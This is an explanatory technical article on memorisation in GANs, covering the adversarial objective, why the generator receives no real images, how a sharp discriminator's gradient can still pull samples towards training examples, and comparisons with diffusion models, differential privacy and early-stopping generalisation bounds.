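# Why GAN generators rarely copy their training examples, and what that does and does not show about generalisation

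## How a GAN is trained, and what counts as copying

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for producing new examples that resemble a given collection, most often of images. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real one from the collection. The generator never receives a real image, and it changes only in response to a correction signal computed from the discriminator's score. Trained GANs rarely reproduce their training images, and researchers disagree about why and about whether this means the generator has learned anything more general.

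A generator that reproduces its training set leaks any private data in it, so nobody can safely share its output as synthetic data in place of the real records. The 2023 paper *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks* tests attacks for identifying which genomes a GAN was trained on. Courts have also considered memorisation in copyright cases, though so far not over GANs. The Munich regional court held that a music model reproduces songs by memorising them, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The High Court in London had treated an image model's weights as learned patterns, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*, and then gave the claimant permission to appeal.

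### One round of training

The generator, G, takes a latent vector z, which is a list of perhaps a hundred random numbers drawn from a fixed, simple distribution p_z. It outputs one sample, the image G(z). The same z always gives the same image, so all the variety in the output comes from z. The generator's distribution, p_g, describes how often each image appears over repeated draws of z.

The discriminator, D, takes an image x and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that x is real. Creswell, White and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the generator to an art forger and the discriminator to an art expert, though, unusually, this forger never sees a genuine painting.

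Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks to play a game over a single quantity V:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here p_data is the distribution of real images, and 𝔼 stands for an average. The first term is high when real images get high scores, and the second is high when generated images get low scores. Training adjusts D to increase V and G to decrease it, though G can affect only the second term. A discriminator that gives 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every generated one reaches V = 2 log 0.9, about −0.21. If it cannot distinguish real images from generated ones and gives 0.5 to everything, V is 2 log 0.5, about −1.39.

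In practice training alternates between the two networks in small steps. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of m latent vectors and run them through the generator.
2. Draw a batch of m real examples. This is the only step at which real examples enter.
3. Score both batches, and change the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))).
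4. Draw m fresh latent vectors, and change the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average of log(1 − D(G(z))).

Steps 1 to 3 can be repeated several times before step 4. Goodfellow and colleagues did them once per round, which takes the least computation. They note that training the discriminator to its optimum every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would make it overfit. If the generator is instead trained for too long without enough updates to the discriminator, it maps too many different latent vectors to the same image, which they call "the Helvetica scenario".

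It helps to write out the signal that reaches the generator in step 4. For a single latent vector, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\log(1-D(G(z))) = -\frac{1}{1-D(G(z))}\; J^{\top}\,\nabla_x D(G(z))$$

where θ_g stands for the generator's parameters and J for the derivatives of the output pixels with respect to them. The last factor, ∇_x D, records for each pixel of the generated image how a small change there would alter the score. No real image appears anywhere in the expression. The discriminator's own parameters do appear, inside D, and by late in training step 3 has adjusted those parameters on real images many thousands of times. Anything the generator picks up about the training set, it picks up through them.

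In practice, people run step 4 with a different generator loss. Early in training, generated images are so poor that the discriminator scores them close to 0, where the original loss is almost flat. Suppose D(G(z)) = 0.01, and consider a small change in the discriminator's raw output, before the usual sigmoid function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity log(1 − D) changes at a rate of 0.01 per unit of raw output, whereas log D changes at a rate of 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which gives much stronger gradients at the start and leaves the resting point of the game unchanged. With this loss, real examples still enter only at step 2.

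What does the discriminator's score mean, if the discriminator is as good as it can be? Hold the generator fixed, and the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

The best discriminator gives a score of 3/4 to an image three times as likely to come from the data as from the generator, and 0 to an image that only the generator makes. Because the score measures relative frequency, even a perfectly convincing face scores below 1/2 if the generator produces it more often than it occurs in the data. Step 4 moves samples towards higher scores, where the generator produces too few of the images found in the data. At the global optimum of the game, the two distributions are the same and the score is 1/2 everywhere, so step 4 no longer moves the samples.

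### What a finite training set changes

The description so far assumes that we can draw new samples from p_data whenever we need them, but in practice we can't. Someone training a GAN on human faces, for example, has only a fixed set of n photographs, and the batch in step 2 comes from that set.

So training draws examples from a different distribution, the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples probability 1/n and everything else probability zero. With 1,000 training photographs, each has probability 0.001. A photograph of someone who isn't in the training set has probability zero, and so does an image of television static.

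The original paper's algorithm says to draw the real batch from the "data generating distribution", and Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, blame a good deal of later confusion on this slip between the two. They also work out what it does to the optimal discriminator. For n training examples and n generated samples, the best score at a point x becomes

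$$d_n(x) = \frac{\text{number of training examples equal to } x}{\text{number of training examples equal to } x + \text{number of generated samples equal to } x}$$

With continuous data, a generated image practically never matches a real one in every pixel, so the best score is 1 at every training photograph and 0 at every generated one. At all other points any value does equally well, because the objective is not evaluated there. Those points include every held-out example, meaning a real example from the same source as the training set that was not used in training. The smooth ratio in the previous formula no longer applies, and nothing in the objective itself makes an unseen face score higher than static.

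In practice, discriminators give sensible scores to unseen faces at least some of the time. They are networks of limited size that training adjusts in small steps, so their scores cannot easily jump from 1 to 0 between two nearly identical images. Much of the disagreement over copying is about how smooth the scores are and how long they stay smooth as training continues.

### Four outcomes

Suppose we have a training set of 1,000 photographs, each of a different person, and a held-out set of photographs of another 1,000 people from the same population. A generated image counts as a copy if its distance from a training image is within a chosen threshold. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, measure distance in pixels and set the threshold at a quarter of the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour. If that median is 8 units for the faces, a generated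 face within 2 units of a training photograph is a copy.

**Copying.** The generator produces a face 1 unit away from photograph 417, showing the same woman with the same tilt of the head and a slightly blurrier background. Producing such copies is called memorisation. The clearest examples come from diffusion models, a different kind of generative model that receives training examples directly and learns to remove noise from them. Majhi and Bagchi trained one on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Of 500 samples, 401 were copies, which together reproduced 128 of the 200 training images.

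A GAN can overfit its training set without copying any single example. Suppose 800 of 1,000 generated faces are closer to a training photograph than to any held-out photograph, when we would expect about 500 by chance, but none is within 2 units of a training photograph. A typical sample might combine the hairline and jaw of the woman in training photograph 417 with someone else's eyes.

Majhi and Bagchi found one GAN in this condition, which they had trained on only 50 images. Of its samples, 83.6% lay nearer to a training image than to a held-out one, but none of 500 was a copy. When they shuffled the labels marking which real images had been used for training, a result that lopsided came up about once in ninety tries. But they also trained six other GANs, on 100 to 50,000 images, and the same measure showed no clear preference for the training images in any of them.

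The evidence from diffusion models is fuller. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, ran an experiment close to the face example. They trained models on separate sets of 1,024 face photographs and started them from identical noise. Early in training, two such models produced nearly the same faces. Later the faces diverged, and some came to resemble their own model's training photographs, while the error on held-out photographs was still falling. By a common test for replication, fewer than one sample in a thousand was a copy. So a model can lean towards its training set while the usual measure of its performance is still improving.

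A model can also retain traces of its training images when its samples contain almost no copies. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes a diffusion model trained on 2,000 images that produced 4 copies in 50,000 samples. A statistic computed from the model for each image still separated training images from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.897, which means it correctly ranked a training image against a held-out one about nine times in ten.

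**Mode collapse onto new images.** The generator makes only 40 faces, with tiny variations. None of them belongs to anyone in the training set, and they are no closer to the training faces than to the held-out faces. A search for copies therefore does not reveal that almost all the variety in the population is missing.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a milder form of this in GANs of that period. A batch of about 400 generated celebrity faces had at least a 50% chance of including two that a person would call duplicates, and the duplicates did not match the nearest training photographs. Such a pair would be unlikely among 400 real strangers.

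Lost variety and copying can occur separately. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) illustrates this with data that form two equally large bell-shaped clusters. A model that matches one cluster perfectly but produces nothing from the other has lost half the variety without copying. A model that draws training examples at random, with replacement, copies every time but covers both clusters.

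A generator **generalises** when its distribution is close to the one the training photographs came from, and not only to the 1,000 photographs themselves. It produces faces of people who are in neither the training set nor the held-out set. Ages, poses and lighting, including unusual combinations of them, appear in roughly the same proportions as in the population. A sample occasionally resembles a training photograph by chance, about as often as one resembles a held-out photograph.

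Good scores for image quality do not show which of these outcomes has occurred. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) points out that a model that outputs only near-duplicates of its training data can do well on the common measures, even when its output is compared with held-out images. Finding no copies does not show which outcome has occurred either. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified diffusion model in which the training error can vanish without the samples collapsing onto the training set, but generalisation still fails at nearly the same point.

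Papers define "overfitting" and "memorisation" differently, so two papers can report opposite findings about whether GANs memorise and both be right. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) observes that generative models have no generally accepted notion of overfitting. It measures memorisation by whether generated samples lie closer to the training data than real test samples do, and a generator can meet that condition without copying any training example. Meehan and colleagues' term "data-copying" is similarly broad. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) uses a narrower definition, under which a GAN overfits only when its images are nearly indistinguishable from the training images and cover all of them.

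There are three competing views on why GAN generators rarely copy their training examples and what this shows. One is that a generator doesn't copy training examples because it never receives them, which Goodfellow and colleagues cautiously raised as a possibility in 2014. Another is that the training objective favours copying, but training stops short of the optimum. As *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2021) recounts, the true optimum on a finite training set is the empirical distribution. The third is that a lack of copies is weak evidence that a GAN has learned the data distribution, because a generator that has collapsed to producing only a few dozen new faces would also show no copying.

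## The case that a generator cannot copy what it never sees

The idea that a GAN's design keeps it from copying goes back to two sentences near the end of Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper. After listing other, mostly computational advantages of their method, they wrote that adversarial models "may also gain some statistical advantage" because the generator learns only from gradients that flow through the discriminator. Training therefore does not copy components of the input directly into the generator's parameters, they argued. They did not test whether the advantage exists. As evidence that their own model had not memorised its training data, they printed generated images next to the nearest training images.

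### How the claim grew firmer

Two years later, Goodfellow (2016) made a stronger claim in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. He wrote that the generator's cost function makes no direct reference to the training data, and that all information about the data comes through what the discriminator has learned. He concluded, in brackets, that GANs resist overfitting, since in practice a generator never gets the chance to "directly copy" an image from the training set. The 2014 paper had said only that GANs "may" gain a statistical advantage, though the word "directly" still limits the 2016 claim.

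*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) described it as a prevailing intuition that GANs do not memorise their training sets, and presented evidence against that intuition. The argument then spread to fields where privacy matters. In *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) compared a GAN with a diffusion model on brain scans and chest x-rays, and wrote that the generator never seeing the training images "will limit memorization". AI Magazine (2025), a trade publication, quoted a speaker as saying that the generative model "never, ever sees real data", just above a passage headed "Privacy by design". The speaker added that the discriminator has seen real data.

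Other writers were more cautious. Bousquet, Livni and Moran (2019), in *Synthetic Data Generators*, wrote that the generator's "masked" access to the data potentially makes memorisation less likely, but warned in the same paragraph that information could leak through the discriminator's feedback. *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), a survey of ways to protect data in generative AI, says only that the indirect training "might" explain why GANs memorise less than diffusion models. None of these writers says that a generator cannot memorise, but someone who reads on a page about privacy only that it never sees real data could easily believe so.

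### What the gradient contains

The argument rests on the chain rule, which showed earlier that no real image appears in the generator's gradient. For the loss that people use in practice, which raises log D(G(z)), the gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\log D(G(z)) = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x \log D(x)\Big|_{x=G(z)}$$

J has one row for each pixel value and one column for each parameter. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, so the right-hand factor is a list of 3,072 slopes, each giving the rate at which the log-score rises as one pixel value increases. Multiplying by the transpose of J converts those slopes into a change for every parameter.

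Suppose instead that we assigned the latent vector z to one particular training photograph, x_i, and trained the generator to reconstruct it by minimising the squared distance ‖G(z) − x_i‖². The gradient would be

$$\nabla_{\theta_g}\lVert G(z)-x_i\rVert^2 = 2\,J^{\top}\,(G(z)-x_i)$$

The reconstruction gradient multiplies the same J by a vector that contains the photograph. If a pixel has brightness 0.3 in the generated image and 0.8 in the photograph, this vector includes the difference of −0.5, which gives the direction and size of the change needed. A discriminator's gradient includes only the slope of its score at 0.3. That slope might show that a brighter pixel would score higher, but not how bright the pixel should end up or whether any training photograph has that brightness.

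The contrast is clearest for a generator that ignores z and stores a single image as its parameters, so that J is the identity matrix. One step of gradient descent on the reconstruction loss, with a learning rate of 1/2, then replaces the stored image with x_i exactly. The adversarial update contains no term that could copy x_i into the parameters this way.

In a GAN, the photograph x_i affects the generator only through the discriminator's weights, which change in step 3 of each training round. In that step, the photograph's contribution mixes with those of the rest of the batch and with everything already in the weights. The new weights then determine the slopes that reach the generator.

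The discriminator is the generator's only source of information about the training set. If the generator's starting parameters and all the latent vectors are fixed, two different training sets that produce the same sequence of discriminator weights will also produce generators with identical parameters. The premise fails if the generator is also trained with a loss that compares its samples with real images. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) detected overfitting in GANs with such a loss but not in ordinary GANs.

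### How little a discriminator might pass on

A premise about the route of the information does not limit the amount. For that we need some reason to think that the discriminator loses the details of individual photographs, and in one simple case it provably does. Let the discriminator be linear, so that D(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, w is a list of weights with one per pixel, and b is a single number. Its gradient is

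$$\nabla_x\log D(x) = (1-D(x))\,w$$

Every generated image therefore moves in the same direction, w, and only the size of the step differs. If w and b start at zero and the first update uses the whole training set, with equally many generated images and a learning rate of η, then

$$w = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(\bar{x}-\bar{g})$$

where x̄ is the average training photograph and ḡ the average generated image. With 1,000 photographs, each one supplies a thousandth of x̄. Once the two averages agree, the best linear discriminator gives 1/2 to everything and the generator stops changing, whatever its individual images look like. Nothing in this process pulls a sample towards photograph 417 in particular.

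I think this is the best purely mathematical version of the argument, but it depends heavily on the discriminator being so simple.

With a single training photograph, x̄ is that photograph, and even a linear discriminator would move samples straight towards it. Real discriminators are far larger than a linear one. The GAN that Akbar and colleagues trained on chest x-rays had 28.9 million discriminator parameters, slightly more than its generator, and in one experiment the training set was only 1,300 images. How much information the gradient of such a network can carry about one image depends on the discriminator, and the chain rule does not settle it.

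### The contrast with denoising

Diffusion models make the natural comparison, because their training loss is a reconstruction loss. We take a training photograph x_i, add random noise of strength σ (here a number, not the sigmoid) to get a noisy image y, and train a network f to recover the photograph by minimising ‖f(y) − x_i‖². With a finite training set we can write down the best possible f. It is an average of the training photographs, weighted by how likely each was to have produced y:

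$$f^*(y)=\sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

Suppose the training set is two numbers, 0 and 10, instead of photographs, and the noisy value is 3. With heavy noise, σ = 5, the weights are about 0.69 and 0.31 and the best guess is 3.1, which is neither training example. With light noise, σ = 1, nearly all the weight falls on 0, and the best guess is within a ten-millionth of 0. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in stages, from heavy to light, so a model with the ideal f would finish on a training example.

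Majhi and Bagchi use this to explain why diffusion models copy and GANs don't. The exact minimiser of the denoising objective is the training set smoothed by the noise, whereas an adversarial objective requires only that two distributions match. The adversarial objective doesn't pair samples with training examples, and it doesn't force even a completely collapsed generator to make a pixel-exact copy. Goodfellow had made a similar point by comparing GAN training to a strange kind of reinforcement learning, in which the generator gets a reward for the image it makes from z but never a target image for that z. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, it also gets the gradient of the reward. The medical-imaging paper *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) likewise attributes the greater risk in diffusion models to their explicit training on reconstruction.

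This comparison between diffusion models and GANs is uneven because it considers the optimum of the denoising objective but only the form of the adversarial one. When the training set is finite, a GAN generator that matches its distribution exactly also outputs only training examples. Diffusion models, meanwhile, often stay well away from their optimum. The one that Majhi and Bagchi trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images made no copies in 500 samples. The training signals still differ, since denoising gives the model the correct answer for every noisy input, while a GAN's generator has to learn by following the discriminator's gradients.

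### What the derivation supports

The chain rule proves that a GAN's generator does no direct copying, in the sense that no update contains a training example. This does not rule out reproducing one indirectly. Bousquet and colleagues imagine a painter, Lisa, whose mentor Mona accuses her of copying one of Mona's paintings. Lisa's easiest defence would be that she never saw it. Since a student has to see some paintings, they propose testing instead whether Lisa might have painted the same picture if that painting had not been among those she learned from. The easy defence holds for a GAN's generator with every photograph in the training set, but the generator may still fail the second test. If Mona stood behind Lisa and corrected every brushstroke, Lisa could reproduce a painting she had never seen. Goodfellow suggested thinking of the discriminator as a teacher, since it shares its estimates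 freely with the generator.

Differential privacy turns the second test into mathematics. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set E of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in E]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy with small ε and δ, no single photograph can change the result much. Anything we compute from a private result without going back to the data is private too. *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* (2018) applies this rule to GANs. If we add enough noise when training the discriminator, the same guarantee covers the generator. *Private GANs, Revisited* (2023) therefore adds noise only to the discriminator's gradients. This is the most rigorous use anyone has made of the generator's indirect access to the data, but the protection comes from the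 noise. Without it, we can conclude only that the generator reveals no more than an unprotected discriminator would.

The derivation makes plausible, but does not prove, the separate claim that GANs copy less often than other models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports extracting fewer training images from GANs than from diffusion models, and gives the generator's indirect access to the training data as the difference between them. But the two kinds of model differ in many other ways, and indirect access may not be the full explanation. Majhi and Bagchi also trained six variational autoencoders, which receive training images directly and learn by compressing and rebuilding them. None of the six produced a copy in 500 samples, even with only 200 training images, so indirect access was not needed to prevent copying in that experiment.

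There is also a theorem that seems to favour GANs. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) proves that a GAN trained on m examples and used to generate n samples is differentially private even without added noise, with

$$\delta = \frac{O(n/m)}{\varepsilon\,(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}$$

For one sample from a GAN trained on 1,000 photographs, and a moderate ε, δ is therefore of the order of 1/1,000. A program that only prints randomly chosen training photographs can meet a guarantee of this size. Replacing any one photograph changes its output only one time in a thousand, so it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000. The guarantee limits how much any one photograph matters on average across samples, but it doesn't show that the samples are new.

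GANs can copy training examples, and the derivation does not rule this out. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* showed that GANs can reproduce nearly the whole training set, which is its strict definition of overfitting, once the randomness is removed from training. Ordinary training can produce copies too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* generated about a million samples from each of five ready-made GANs and recovered between 49 and 150 CIFAR-10 training images from each.

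## The case that the game rewards copying

The chain rule describes how information reaches the generator. People who expect GANs to copy instead ask which generator would get the best possible value of the objective on a finite training set. That generator outputs only the training examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 proof is almost enough to show this.

### The optimum is the training set

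Hold the generator fixed and write the objective as an integral over all possible images:

$$V(D,G)=\int \Big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\Big]\,dx$$

If D can take any value at any image, we can maximise this one image at a time. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for the score. The slope of a log y + b log(1 − y) is a/y − b/(1 − y), which is zero when y = a/(a + b). That is the optimal score D* given earlier. Putting it back into V gives the value of the game against the best possible discriminator:

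$$C(G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}\right]$$

To interpret this we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Let m be the half-and-half mixture of real and generated images, (p_data + p_g)/2. Both denominators above equal 2m, so each logarithm contributes −log 2 plus a divergence from m:

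$$C(G)=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_g)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions that don't overlap. So the minimum of C is −log 4, about −1.39, and C reaches it only when p_g equals p_data.

This argument holds for any p_data. In actual training, the real batches come from the empirical distribution, so we can substitute that for p_data and replace the integrals with sums over the training examples. The minimum is still −log 4, but the only generator that attains it now outputs each of the 1,000 training photographs with probability 1/1,000.

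We can work out C for some other generators too, keeping the discriminator unlimited:

| What the generator outputs | C |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 training photographs, equally often | −1.386 |
| 500 of the training photographs, equally often | −0.955 |
| One training photograph, every time | −0.008 |
| New faces, in exactly the population's proportions | 0 |
| Television static | 0 |

Lower values are better for the generator. A generator that has learned the population perfectly gets the worst possible value, the same as one that outputs static. A generator that outputs only training photograph 417 does slightly better than either.

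Goodfellow and colleagues did not spell out this finite version. Their theorem concerns p_data, though their abstract describes the generator "recovering the training data distribution", which could mean either p_data or the distribution of the training examples themselves. Later writers still credit them with the argument, including Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow in a 2018 workshop paper, *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*. They wrote that the objective encourages memorisation if both networks are complex enough. That is compatible with Goodfellow's 2016 remark about direct copying, since the 2018 statement is about the optimum and the remark is about how the generator gets there.

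Sinn and Rawat proved that if we compute V on a fixed list of latent vectors, instead of averaging over all of them, the best generator reproduces the training examples on the listed vectors and can output anything on the others. Ordinary training draws fresh latent vectors each round, which removes this freedom only gradually.

The table also shows a weakness in the argument. With an unlimited discriminator only exact copies count, so a slightly blurred version of photograph 417 gets 0, the same as static. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) analysed the loss for n generated points and n distinct training points. They proved that it is optimal only when the generated points are exactly the training points. They also found nⁿ − n! suboptimal traps, where any small change makes the loss worse. For ten training examples that is almost ten billion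 traps. Each trap consists entirely of training examples, with some repeated and others missing, so a generator stuck in one has both collapsed and copied.

Unless a generated sample is already an exact copy, though, small changes to it mostly leave the discriminator's score unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The optimum matters in practice only if the score rises gradually as a sample approaches a training example.

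### How a gradient can carry a photograph

Suppose it does rise gradually. Taking the gradient of the logarithm of the optimal score gives

$$\nabla_x\log D^*(x)=(1-D^*(x))\,\Big(\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\nabla_x\log p_g(x)\Big)$$

*The Score-Difference Flow for Implicit Generative Modeling* (Weber, 2023) derived this formula for the generator loss used in practice. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to generators that learn to produce in one step what a diffusion model produces in many. The p_data term moves a sample towards places where real images are denser, and the p_g term moves it away from places the generator already fills.

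Now replace each training photograph by a small Gaussian cloud of width s, as though we had added a little noise to it. Close to photograph x_i, the other clouds contribute almost nothing. The log-density there is −‖x − x_i‖²/2s² plus a constant, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\approx\frac{x_i-x}{s^2}$$

This vector points from the generated sample straight at the training photograph.

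Suppose one pixel has brightness 1 in the training photograph and 0.8 in the generated image, and s is 0.1. Suppose also that D is 0.5 at this point and that the generator's own density is locally flat, so its term is zero. The data term is (1 − 0.8)/0.01 = 20, and multiplying by 1 − D gives a pull of 10. This positive pull brightens the pixel towards the training value. If the pixel started at 1.1, the pull would be −5 and would darken it.

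The same calculation holds for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient has as many entries as the photograph, so it can carry information about every value. Someone who knew s and D could recover the photograph from a single gradient by computing x + s²∇log D/(1 − D). For the pixel above, that is 0.8 + 0.01 × 10/0.5, which is 1. This works because the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the example. In general, the slope at one brightness doesn't show where the pixel should end up.

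Weber also showed that we can split every generator update into two steps without changing the result. We first move the generated image slightly along the discriminator's gradient, and then train the generator to reconstruct the moved image from the same latent vector. In the example, a step size of 0.02 moves the pixel to 0.8 + 0.02 × 10 = 1, which is the training value. The adversarial update is then the same, up to its overall size, as the update from a reconstruction loss on the training photograph. Goodfellow was right that the generator isn't given a target image for z, but an accurate enough discriminator can supply one.

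This also weakens the contrast with diffusion models. When several training examples are close enough to matter, Weber's general formula for the smoothed data term is

$$\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)=\frac{f^*(x)-x}{s^2}$$

where f* is the ideal denoiser from the earlier comparison. In the example with training values 0 and 10, a generated value of 3 feels a pull of −3 when s = 1, towards a copy. When s = 5 the pull is a feeble 0.004, towards 3.1, which is not in the training set. A smooth discriminator blends the examples, while a sharp one singles out the nearest.

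*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves more generally that if we add Gaussian noise to the images before computing the optimal discriminator, the gradient moves generated samples away from each other and towards real points, weighted by those points' probability and closeness. Sinn and Rawat showed that, even with this kind of noise, the best generator on a finite list of latent vectors reproduces the training examples, so the noise does not remove the reward for copying.

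### How sharp real discriminators are

The worked example assumes that the discriminator is optimal, an assumption that Weber notes "almost never holds in actual practice". The value s stands for how steeply the scores change around individual training examples. Nobody sets it in an ordinary GAN, where it depends on the network and on how long the network trains.

A discriminator's limited size does little on its own to stop it from separating training images from generated ones. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) proved that a network with one hidden layer can separate the scores of n real images and m generated ones by a fixed margin, using a number of parameters proportional to d(m + n), where d is the number of pixel values per image. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 generated ones, that is about 6 million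 parameters, up to a constant factor, which is well within the range of ordinary discriminators.

In their experiments, even a small discriminator with two hidden layers of 64 units overfitted to points drawn from two Gaussian distributions, and adding more points did not prevent this. They concluded that an overfitted discriminator guides the generator towards the training samples rather than the distribution they came from. They also pointed out that the discriminator's slope must get steeper to keep a fixed gap in score between a real image and a generated one as the two get closer. One very close pair can then dominate the average gradient of a batch and pull many other samples towards the same training example.

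In larger GANs, a discriminator can quickly learn to separate training images from generated ones. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* froze an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data and each time trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This is weaker evidence for copying than it looks, because a discriminator can separate the sets by spotting a flaw that all the generated images share. Its gradient would then help the generator remove that flaw without pushing it towards any particular training image.

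Peng and colleagues say that a discriminator that sees images with very little noise can "memorize specific real samples", and that the generator then collapses onto a few images. They did not search for copies, and their figures don't clearly support the diagnosis. When they left out the least noisy tenth of the range, the generated images got worse as measured by FID, a standard distance between the statistics of real and generated images, which rose from 2.43 to 2.96. So the low-noise discriminator was helping the generator, even if it had also memorised real samples.

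### Good early, a copy in the end

If the discriminator starts out smooth and gradually sharpens, the generator would produce new images at first and copy training images later. In *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, Hongkang Yang and Weinan E proved that something like this happens in a simplified GAN.

They removed the generator network in order to isolate the discriminator's contribution. In its place they put a density p, a function on the d-dimensional unit cube whose value training can change directly at every point. Their discriminator is

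$$D(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(w,b)}\big[a(w,b)\,\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)\big]$$

which is a weighted average of a great many simple functions with random w and b. Only the weights a(w, b) learn. The discriminator maximises its average score on real examples minus its average score on generated ones, with a penalty on the size of a. This is a form of the Wasserstein GAN loss, a common alternative to the 2014 objective. If the discriminator learns so fast that it is always optimal, the whole game reduces to one equation:

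$$\frac{d}{dt}p_t=k*\big(P^{(n)}-P_t\big)$$

Here P⁽ⁿ⁾ is the empirical distribution, P_t is the model's distribution at training time t, and k∗ is a kind of blurring that the random functions determine. The model's density rises where the blurred training set has more weight than the blurred model, and falls where it has less. After heavy blurring, 1,000 photographs look much like the population they came from, so the density at first moves towards the population.

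Yang and E measure the error by the Wasserstein distance W₂, roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

$$W_2\big(p_*,\,p_t^{(n)}\big)\le\sqrt d\,\frac{\lVert p_*-p_0\rVert_H}{\sqrt t}+\sqrt d\,\frac{4\sqrt{2\log 2d}+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}\;t$$

where p_* is the population's density, p_0 is the starting density, and the norm ‖·‖_H measures how hard their difference is to express with the discriminator's functions. (If p_t strays from being a valid density, they replace it by the nearest one.) The term divided by √t shrinks as the model approaches the population. The term multiplied by t grows as the accidents of this particular training set build up in the model.

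The best time to stop is when the two balance, which happens at a time proportional to (n/log d)^(1/3). The error is then of order √d (log d/n)^(1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many examples, whatever the dimension. A perfect copy of the training set does far worse by this measure because it suffers from the curse of dimensionality, which early stopping avoids. The copy's distance from the population shrinks only at about the rate n^(−1/d), so with 3,072 pixel values, halving that distance would take about 2³⁰⁷² times as many photographs.

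The rate is more impressive than the bound's actual value. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 46 at the best stopping time, even on the generous assumption that the norm is 1. Two distributions on the cube can be at most about 55 apart, so the bound would rule out very little for real images.

Yang and E also analysed a version with a weaker penalty on the discriminator, in which the density and the discriminator learn at comparable speeds, as they do in most GANs. Early stopping still works, but the exponent drops from 1/6 to 1/8, so halving the error takes 256 times as many examples.

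If training continues, both versions converge to the empirical distribution, because the blurring weakens fine detail but never removes it. For a small region around photograph 417 that contains no other training photograph, the probability that the model generates an image inside it tends to 1/n. In the version with an always-optimal discriminator, each component of the blurred difference between model and training set decays like e^(−λt), at its own rate λ. By t = 10, a component with λ = 1 has almost vanished, while one with λ = 0.001 still has 99% of its starting size. Broad features of the data typically have large λ, and the detail that separates one photograph from its neighbours has small λ, so the model learns that detail last.

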